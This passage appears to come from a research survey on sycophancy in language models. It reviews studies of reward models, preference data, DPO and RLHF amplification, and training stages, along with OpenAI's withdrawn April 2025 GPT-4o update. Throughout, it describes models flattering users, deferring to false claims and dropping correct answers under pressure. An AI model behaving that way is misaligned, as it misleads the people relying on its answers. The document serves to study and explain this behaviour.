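A stricter version keeps both answers fixed and changes only the user's view. Suppose a reward model scores "The capital is Canberra" 1.2 points above "The capital is Sydney" when the user guesses Canberra, but only 0.4 points above it when the user guesses Sydney. The correct answer scores higher both times, but the user's guess changes its lead by 0.8 points. One can read the lead as 0.8 points for being correct, plus 0.4 if the user guessed Canberra or minus 0.4 if the user guessed Sydney. On a harder question, where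 being correct adds only 0.2 points, the same reward model would prefer the wrong answer whenever the user suggested it.

With an existing dataset, a developer can label which answer in each pair agrees more with the user and count how often raters chose it. This takes less work than rewriting the answers, which isn't possible here, but it is less exact because the answers also differ in other ways.

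### What human raters preferred

The best-known study of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured most of what that reward model had learned.

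Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone predicted raters' choices better in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. When the user is wrong, these two preferences favour different answers and partly cancel out, so the regression alone doesn't show that raters prefer agreeable falsehoods.

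In a later audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted agreement from sycophancy. Using HH-RLHF and two other human preference datasets, they had a model label whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

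| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF comes from cases where agreement is reasonable. This weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it. But Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, has its largest gap in the table for invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. They could not test this because they audited labels and didn't train models on them.

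### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction written by a person, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. The preference model (another name for a reward model) was the one Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. It had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and model judgements of harmlessness.

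The preference model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no details and the model may have been rewarding explanation as much as agreement. The sycophantic answer usually scored lower than corrections that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored higher 45% of the time.

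For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest. The test therefore estimates how a preference model would rate very persuasive sycophantic answers. Ordinary ones would probably be preferred less often.

Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. Because they were not the users who held the misconception, vanity is unlikely to explain their errors. They may have been unable to tell which answer was true, in which case more labels from similar raters would not fully solve the problem.

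### What optimisation did to each kind of sycophancy

A reward model that sometimes prefers sycophantic answers doesn't necessarily produce a more sycophantic assistant. Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds:

- feedback sycophancy, where the model praises a text more when the user likes it
- answer sycophancy, where a user's tentative suggestion changes the accuracy of the model's answer
- mimicry sycophancy, where the user attributes a poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the error, although it can name the right poet when asked.

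*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* first tests best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the preference model picks one. As N rose to 32, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. In a separate 52-billion-parameter model, trained with a different preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. The same kind of sycophancy can rise or fall depending on the model, the reward and the method of optimisation. All three kinds were present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT also contribute.

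Even where sycophancy fell, a better reward could have reduced it further. The researchers added to the preference model's input a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling with this version gave consistently less sycophantic answers than with the ordinary preference model. In another test, they drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary preference model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, would have picked a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time.

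### From biased comparisons to a more sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why the direction of the effect varies. They trace the effect from the raters' choices to the trained model, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

Their argument starts with prompts in which the user is wrong. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a difference in reward between the two kinds of answer. The bias in these comparisons is the average, across all such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 57.4% of the time in every pair, the bias is log(0.574/0.426), or about 0.3.

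If the reward model's score differences match the raters' log-odds exactly, agreeing answers score higher than correcting answers by the same 0.3 on average. An imperfect fit can shrink or even reverse this gap, but Shapira and colleagues prove that it stays positive when the bias is large enough relative to the fitting error.

Optimisation then turns the reward into behaviour by reweighting each answer by *e*^{*r*/β}, as in the earlier formula for π\*. Let *A* be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The change in the probability of agreement is

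$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and *Z* is the rescaling factor. (Shapira and colleagues define β as the strength of optimisation, so a β of 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.) Sycophancy rises exactly when the answers that gain the most weight tend to be agreeing ones.

When the penalty for drift is strong, so that β is large, this simplifies to

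$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where *p* is the starting probability of agreement and the bars denote average rewards. The direction now depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.3 higher than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.667. At β = 0.1, training multiplies them by *e*³, or about 20.1, which gives odds of 13.4 and a 93% probability of agreement. At β = 1, the probability would reach only 47%. If correcting answers had the 0.3 advantage instead, agreement would fall to about 3% at β = 0.1. The same optimiser can therefore produce sycophancy or nearly remove it, depending on which kind of answer raters modestly favour.

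The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model never agrees with a falsehood, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the reward has nothing to amplify. A low starting rate gives only limited protection, because with the same reward gap and β = 0.1, a rate of 1% rises to 17%.

The average reward can also mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user. Raters prefer nine in ten of these to any correction 60% of the time, but prefer the remaining tenth, which is crude flattery, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are −0.09, which favours correction. At β = 0.1, however, training almost eliminates the crude flattery and multiplies the odds of each other agreeing answer, relative to a correction, by 57.7. Overall agreement rises to 97%. Developers auditing a reward model should therefore check the highest-scoring answers in each group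 as well as the averages. Shapira and colleagues warn of the same sensitivity and derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the rise.

### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three open reward models favour agreement. The models had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human preferences. Each model scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar across the three models, with no clear improvement in the larger ones.

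Correction therefore received a higher reward than agreement on most prompts, and the theory predicts that optimisation should reduce sycophancy on those prompts. Best-of-N sampling confirmed this, as sycophancy fell with increasing N on those prompts and rose on the prompts where agreement received the higher reward. A Llama 3 model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint it started from, although that comparison covers only one pair of models.

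The 30–40% figure depends on how the researchers made the answers. They gave the model one instruction to support the user and another to put factual accuracy first. The answers could also differ in warmth, length and hedging, which the researchers didn't control. Some prompts have no wrong answer, such as one in which the user suggests "Blue" as the model's favourite colour. The test that keeps the answers fixed and changes the user's view would remove the difference in style.

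Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to reward agreement with it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this conjecture, but the three datasets in that audit differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

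Replacing human judges with a model doesn't remove the problem if the model's instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B against rubrics for 20 values, and against opposite rubrics that de-emphasised each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately on an average of 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained to de-emphasise it. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had selected those values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. For 20 randomly chosen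 values, the direction varied.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Preference training can also increase sycophancy even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 Instruct. The test used 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without naming another answer. The SFT checkpoint dropped its correct answer 12.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 31.6%.

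Nothing in the preference pairs obviously taught this, and they would have passed the test described at the start of this section. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and 11 pairs contained a factual correction by the user. A model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

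Blank and colleagues propose that the effect comes from which models wrote the answers. Half of OLMo 3's preference pairs simply label an answer from Qwen3 32B as preferred and one from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. The reward that best fits these labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the 32B model's probability of writing a given answer and the 0.6B model's. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the 32B model from the 0.6B model, and the two differ in how readily they capitulate.

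To test this, the researchers trained 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, using a different pair of writers for each student. The log ratio of the two writers' capitulation rates explained about three-quarters of the variation among the students (*R*² = 0.76). The table shows seven of the pairs.

| Writer of preferred answers | Writer of rejected answers | Writers' capitulation rates | Student's rate |
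|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3%, 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9%, 26.3% | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |

The difference between the two writers' capitulation rates affected the student more than the preferred writer's own rate did. Llama 3.1 8B capitulated far more often than Qwen3 4B, but the student trained to prefer Llama's answers capitulated only half as often as the one trained to prefer Qwen's, because the writer paired with Llama was also quite sycophantic.

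In most of these pairs the more sycophantic writer is also the larger model, so the student could be picking up something else that comes with size. The OLMo 2 pairs help separate the two because the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Preferring its answers raised the student's capitulation rate, and preferring the larger model's answers did not. In the first Llama pair, however, the writers capitulated about equally often, yet the student's rate rose from 12.5% to 21.9%. The difference in sycophancy between the writers is therefore a good predictor of the student's change but probably not the whole mechanism.

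Reversing the labels of the original Qwen pair almost eliminated capitulation, but it isn't a usable fix. The student learned to prefer the answers of a very weak model, and its accuracy on the full exam set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often gave no recognisable answer.

The half of OLMo 3's preference data that a GPT model had judged was less harmful. Training on it alone gave a capitulation rate of 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for the half built from a stronger and a weaker model. The judged pairs came from a pool of 23 models, so the contrast between preferred and rejected responses didn't depend on a single pair of models. Tülu 3, whose preference data also came from a varied pool with a GPT judge, capitulated slightly less after DPO (7.0%) than before it (11.4%). When Blank and colleagues rebuilt that data with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

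The training method also contributed. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers from OLMo 3's preference data produced a rate of 21.3%, compared with 31.6% after DPO. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers produced rates from 32% to 45%. Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour did not lower the rate.

These results cover student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of test. When the user named a specific wrong option, OLMo 3 gave way about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so a developer who used only those prompts would have missed the change. The tendency may have originated in human preferences that shaped the larger Qwen model, but this route can pass it on without any human rater favouring flattery.

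### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

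OpenAI partly blames a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Adding a reward signal could reverse the direction of training if the signal is weighted heavily enough. Suppose the primary reward scores agreeing with a mistaken user 0.2 lower than correcting them, while user feedback scores it 0.3 higher. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, agreement scores 0.10 lower overall. If it makes up 50%, agreement scores 0.05 higher. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with 40% agreement would end at 20% in the first case and 52% in the second.

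*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations before release missed the problem, though some testers found the model slightly "off". The company released the update anyway because of positive results in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users. Those tests had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on the immediate reactions of the people being flattered.

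This is strong evidence that changes in post-training can make a production model noticeably more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about how much the feedback signal contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without that signal.

### Whether rewarding agreement harms calibration

Sycophancy and overconfidence could share a cause if rewarding agreement with false claims also weakens the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. Each prompt paired a trivia question with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. Reinforcement learning gave the model +1 for agreeing with the user, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for anything else. A control model received SFT on the correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000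 exam questions with no user suggestion.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

Calibration didn't collapse, despite the title. The difference between the two trained models is tiny, and if they were equally well calibrated, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time (*p* = 0.41).

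The experiment can't rule out a real effect either. Sahoo reports no sycophancy rate after training, so the reward may not have made the model sycophantic. The "base" model already behaved like an instruction-tuned assistant and corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts. The reward detected agreement by matching words, so a reply that named the planted answer in order to correct it could earn the full +1 if it avoided listed words such as "wrong" and "actually". A second reward favoured words such as "definitely", so even a clear rise in ECE could not have been attributed to agreement alone.

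A model could also become sycophantic but stay well calibrated on neutral questions, since it may defer to users only when they offer a view. For example, it might be 80% confident and 80% accurate when asked neutrally, but still 80% confident and only 50% accurate when a user suggests a wrong answer. A test that used only neutral questions would miss this overconfidence. A better experiment would first confirm that the reward had increased agreement, then measure calibration on the same questions with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one.

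## At which training stage sycophancy appears

Preference training starts from a model that may already be sycophantic, so testing the finished assistant alone can't show how much preference training contributed. To measure this, researchers give the same test to the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model. Such comparisons, made since 2022, have produced conflicting results, partly because "sycophancy" covers behaviours that appear at different stages.

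### Early findings on base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the opinion test described earlier, in which users state their views before the model answers. Their large base models already tended to agree with the user. RLHF didn't reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran the same test on PaLM, a family of Google models. Agreement rose by 19.8% between the base models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. When the researchers removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models no longer favoured the answers that matched those opinions, so the opinions had caused the agreement.

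Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, made the 8-billion-parameter PaLM repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. Nearly all the tuned models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user gave no opinion, but they tended to accept such a sum when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with it.

In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran part of the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and got a different result. The base models agreed with the user at most very slightly more often than chance, and only some later instruction-tuned models clearly exceeded chance.

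These results can all be correct. A base model has no settled role as an assistant. If the prompt has turns marked "Human" and "Assistant", the model continues it the way similar dialogues in its training text tended to continue. Two base models can differ in sycophancy because they learned from different conversations, and the same model can be more sycophantic on some prompts than on others.

Most later papers attributed sycophancy to preference training. Evidence that raters often favour agreement made this plausible, but Yang and colleagues point out that researchers rarely tested the explanation by looking for sycophancy at earlier training stages.

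### Scores at each stage of three open recipes

Yang and colleagues made that check on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, using the three tests introduced earlier:

- SycEval, which counts right answers that turn into wrong ones, uses mathematical and medical questions and four rebuttals, the last of which includes a citation.
- The opinion test by Perez and colleagues covers politics, philosophy and language-processing research. A model that sides with users half the time scores 50%, which is neutral.
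- The ELEPHANT score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

The scores in the table are percentages. "Preference" means APO for SmolLM3 and DPO for the other two models, which then went through RLVR before release.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
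| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

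In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was a rise of only 0.3 points. By contrast, SFT raised the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points. This is strong evidence that preference training didn't create most of the sycophancy in these models.

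The 92% figure still understates the importance of preference training. It is Tülu 3's opinion score after SFT (84.8) divided by its score after DPO (92.0), but on this test only the part of a score above 50 indicates a bias towards the user. By that measure, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the DPO model's bias. Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and DPO contributed 7.2 of them, more than a third.

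OLMo 3 became more sycophantic at the preference stage on all three tests, Tülu 3 on one and SmolLM3 on none, which accounts for the four increases in nine results. These differences show that the training recipe matters, but three recipes are too few to reliably estimate how often preference training raises sycophancy in general.

OLMo 3's opinion score rose most, by 11.7 points, during the final stage of training. Yang and colleagues call this stage RLVR and don't count it as preference training, but it includes the model-graded conversations described earlier, which come close to preference training. Tülu 3's score rose only 1.5 points in its final stage. These figures are consistent with model grading causing much of the rise in OLMo 3, but nobody has tested this by training OLMo 3 without the graded conversations.

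On SycEval, the base models had the highest scores, and the SFT checkpoints scored lower than the base models in all three families. But SmolLM3's score had fallen to 24.5% during mid-training, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. Anyone who compared only SmolLM3's base model with its SFT checkpoint would wrongly conclude that SFT had made it less sycophantic.

### Evidence from the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. On 450 opinion questions, they compared each model's internal activity when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". When they pushed the activity along this direction, judged sycophancy in open-ended answers rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 it barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0.

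They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were all for SFT.

This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring examples often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad" and described named people, so the direction may partly measure warmth. Counting examples also doesn't account for how DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. Blank and colleagues had already shown that preference pairs can raise capitulation even when no individual pair looks sycophantic.

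### Influence and firmness

A score that counts changed answers depends on both how strongly the user's suggestion influenced the model and how strongly the model favoured its answer beforehand. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a preceding suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded its probability for each option.

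The model's firmness is the lead of its own answer *a* over the suggested answer *b*, in log-odds:

$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

The suggestion's influence is the amount by which it reduces this lead. The suggested answer can win only if that influence is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a suggestion has an influence of 1.5. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20, its own answer leads by log 3, or 1.1. The suggestion turns this lead into a deficit of 0.4, so the model changes its answer. If another model gives the two answers 0.95 and 0.01, the lead is 4.6. The suggestion reduces it to 3.1, which leaves the model's own answer about 21 times as likely as the suggested one. The influence is the same in both cases, but a test that counts changed answers would classify only the first model as sycophantic.

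Training can make a model easier to influence and still lower its score on such a test. If training doubles the influence from 1.5 to 3 but raises the lead from 1.1 to 4.6, the model stops changing its answer because the influence no longer exceeds the lead.

An overconfident model can therefore seem independent. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. On MMLU, the post-trained models gave their own answer a median probability of 0.89 or more, although they were right on only 57% to 71% of the questions. They changed their answers less often than their base models did, but suggestions influenced them at least as much. De Marez and colleagues (2026) similarly found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer. This firmness also makes them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the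 user is right.

### Deference in base models

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further for some speakers than for others. A professor had more influence than a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted had more than one who was unsure. The researchers made ten such comparisons on four question sets in each lineage, meaning a base model and the finished model trained from it. In 196 of the 200 cases, the speaker who had more influence on the base model also had more influence on the finished model.

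The paper concludes that deference comes from pretraining. This is convincing for the ranking but less so for the strength of the effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, but it had between half and all of the influence of a professor's statement, so much of the apparent deference may be a response to seeing a letter in the prompt.

In the base models, the user's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about one unit more than a neutral mention did, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the final post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the difference was two to four units, a factor of about 7 to 55. The difference stayed near the base model's level in both assistants built on Llama 3.1, Meta's own and Tülu 3. Some post-training recipes therefore greatly strengthen a tendency that is already present after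 pretraining.

Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after adding misleading cues to the prompts of five model families. They found that base models "barely cave" and that later training makes models susceptible to the cues. Differences in firmness can't explain this result, because base models' answers are less firm and should change more often. The choice of cues and prompts is a likelier explanation.

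### Capitulation after post-training

To test for capitulation, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the questions into fifths by how firmly the model had held its answer.

The base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in any group, and almost none in the firmest, except that Qwen2.5 exceeded 20% in its two least firm groups. The finished models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Each finished model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness.

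There is less evidence that SFT introduces this behaviour than that post-training as a whole does. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 had separate SFT checkpoints, and the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so it gave no baseline. That leaves Tülu 3, whose SFT checkpoint capitulated much more than its base model, Llama 3.1.

In Tülu 3, DPO then reduced capitulation at every level of firmness, but in OLMo 2, capitulation increased after SFT, again after DPO and again in the final model. DPO can therefore lower or raise capitulation, depending on the rest of the recipe.

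Naming an alternative had a stronger effect than a bare objection. When the user said "I think the answer is B" before the model answered, the post-trained models adopted the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user said it after the model answered, the range was 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every post-training stage. The base version of Llama 3.1 also gave up about half of its answers, regardless of how firm they were.

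Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception. It gave up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones, a better pattern than its base model showed. Firmness should matter this way, because a user's unsupported opinion is a better reason to drop a guess than to drop a well-founded answer. So post-training doesn't have to remove this distinction, though it isn't known which part of Qwen's post-training preserved it.

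### When yielding rises during training

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covered many more stages, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. In the main test, the model reads a short moral account, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite view, objects without stating a view, or makes a neutral remark.

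The neutral remark matters because models also change their verdicts without any pressure. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. An opposing opinion raised that rate by 24 percentage points. Without the neutral remark for comparison, the measured sycophancy rate would have been about 70%, even though most of those changes would have occurred without the user's opposing opinion.

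The point at which yielding rose differed between models:

- In OLMo 3 7B, the extra effect of an opposing opinion jumped from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when developers added instruction data.
- In Apertus v1 8B, an open Swiss model, it was 10 points in the base model and 27 after SFT.
- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already present at the earliest available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend during pretraining.

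OLMo 3 was already sycophantic before SFT, but much of its sycophancy appeared when the training text began to include examples of instructions and answers. Its base model is therefore not a baseline free of instruction data. Instruction data may not be the whole cause, because other parts of the text changed at the same time, and Apertus showed little sycophancy during pretraining although its text also included instruction-style sources. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found an internal direction for sycophancy very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, so the model may represent sycophancy long before it behaves very sycophantically.

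Across 29 lineages, post-training raised the average in some and lowered it in others, with a typical change of 11 percentage points between the base and finished models. The direction also depended on the subject. OLMo 3 7B Instruct yielded less than its base model on the moral accounts but more on factual claims, where the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 39 to 50 points.

### Which questions a model yields on

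Two models with the same average can give in to the user on different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. When the user opposed the planted verdict in the peanut example, the probability of dropping the verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's assistant.

Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predict this pattern in the finished model. In the table, 0 means that a checkpoint's responses to opposing opinions do not improve on the prediction from its answers without pressure, and 1 would be a perfect prediction. A sibling is another assistant trained from the same base model.

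| Finished model | Base | Its SFT checkpoint | Its DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base models predicted almost nothing. In OLMo 3 Think, the pattern was nearly complete after SFT. In OLMo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, about half of it formed during DPO.

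This limits what Yang and colleagues' comparison of average scores can show. If DPO makes a model start yielding on 50 questions and stop yielding on 50 others, the average stays the same, but users who ask the first 50 get worse answers than before. A small change in the average shows that preference training added little sycophancy overall, but it doesn't show that the model yields on the same questions as before.

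Five versions of OLMo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept more of the original pattern. For these versions, the base model's score ranged from 0.33 to 0.94 on a related measure that covers all the forms of pressure in the study.

The finding also helps auditors who can examine only a fifth of the questions closely and want those on which Tülu 3 70B yields most. Choosing questions with the model's own DPO checkpoint found 90% of the right ones, compared with 50% when using another assistant with the same base model and 20% when choosing at random. Test results for such an assistant are therefore a poor substitute for testing the model itself.

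### Why studies of the same model disagree

Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised capitulation in OLMo 3 7B from 12.5% to 31.6%. Yang and colleagues used SycEval, which counts something different, and found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% between the same two stages.

| Study | What the user does | Which answer the model must defend | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | objects without naming another answer | its own correct exam answer | share of answers it drops |
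| Yang and colleagues (SycEval) | gives rebuttals that build up to a citation | its own correct mathematical or medical answer | share that become wrong |
| Yao and colleagues | objects, or names a wrong option | its own correct exam answer | share it drops at each level of firmness |
| Huang and Cai | objects, or states the opposite view | a planted verdict, right or wrong | changes beyond those after a neutral remark |

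A change in sycophancy can appear under weak pressure but not under strong pressure, as happened when users named a wrong option to OLMo 3. If three of SycEval's four rebuttals succeeded 80% of the time at both training stages, and the weakest had the success rates that Blank and colleagues measured, the weakest rebuttal's success rate would more than double. The average across all four would rise only from 63% to 68%.

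The studies agree better on the direction of change. Blank and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues tested capitulation in different ways, and all found that DPO lowered it in Tülu 3. The first two groups also found that DPO raised it in OLMo 3. However, Tülu 3 agreed more with users' opinions after DPO, so training can reduce capitulation and still increase deference.

The results for base models conflict more sharply. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly resist a bare objection, whereas Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time. Yang and colleagues measured rates of 59% to 78%. Stronger rebuttals can explain some of the difference. Llama 3.1, which had the 59% rate on SycEval, also abandoned about half of its answers in Yao and colleagues' test when the user named an alternative.

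Instability may account for more of it. A base model that changes its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark could reach Genadi and colleagues' figure without reacting to the challenge. Prompt format matters too, since base models often fail to continue a conversation properly. Yang and colleagues filtered out malformed replies, and Yao and colleagues excluded one base model entirely, so the remaining answers may not be typical of base models.

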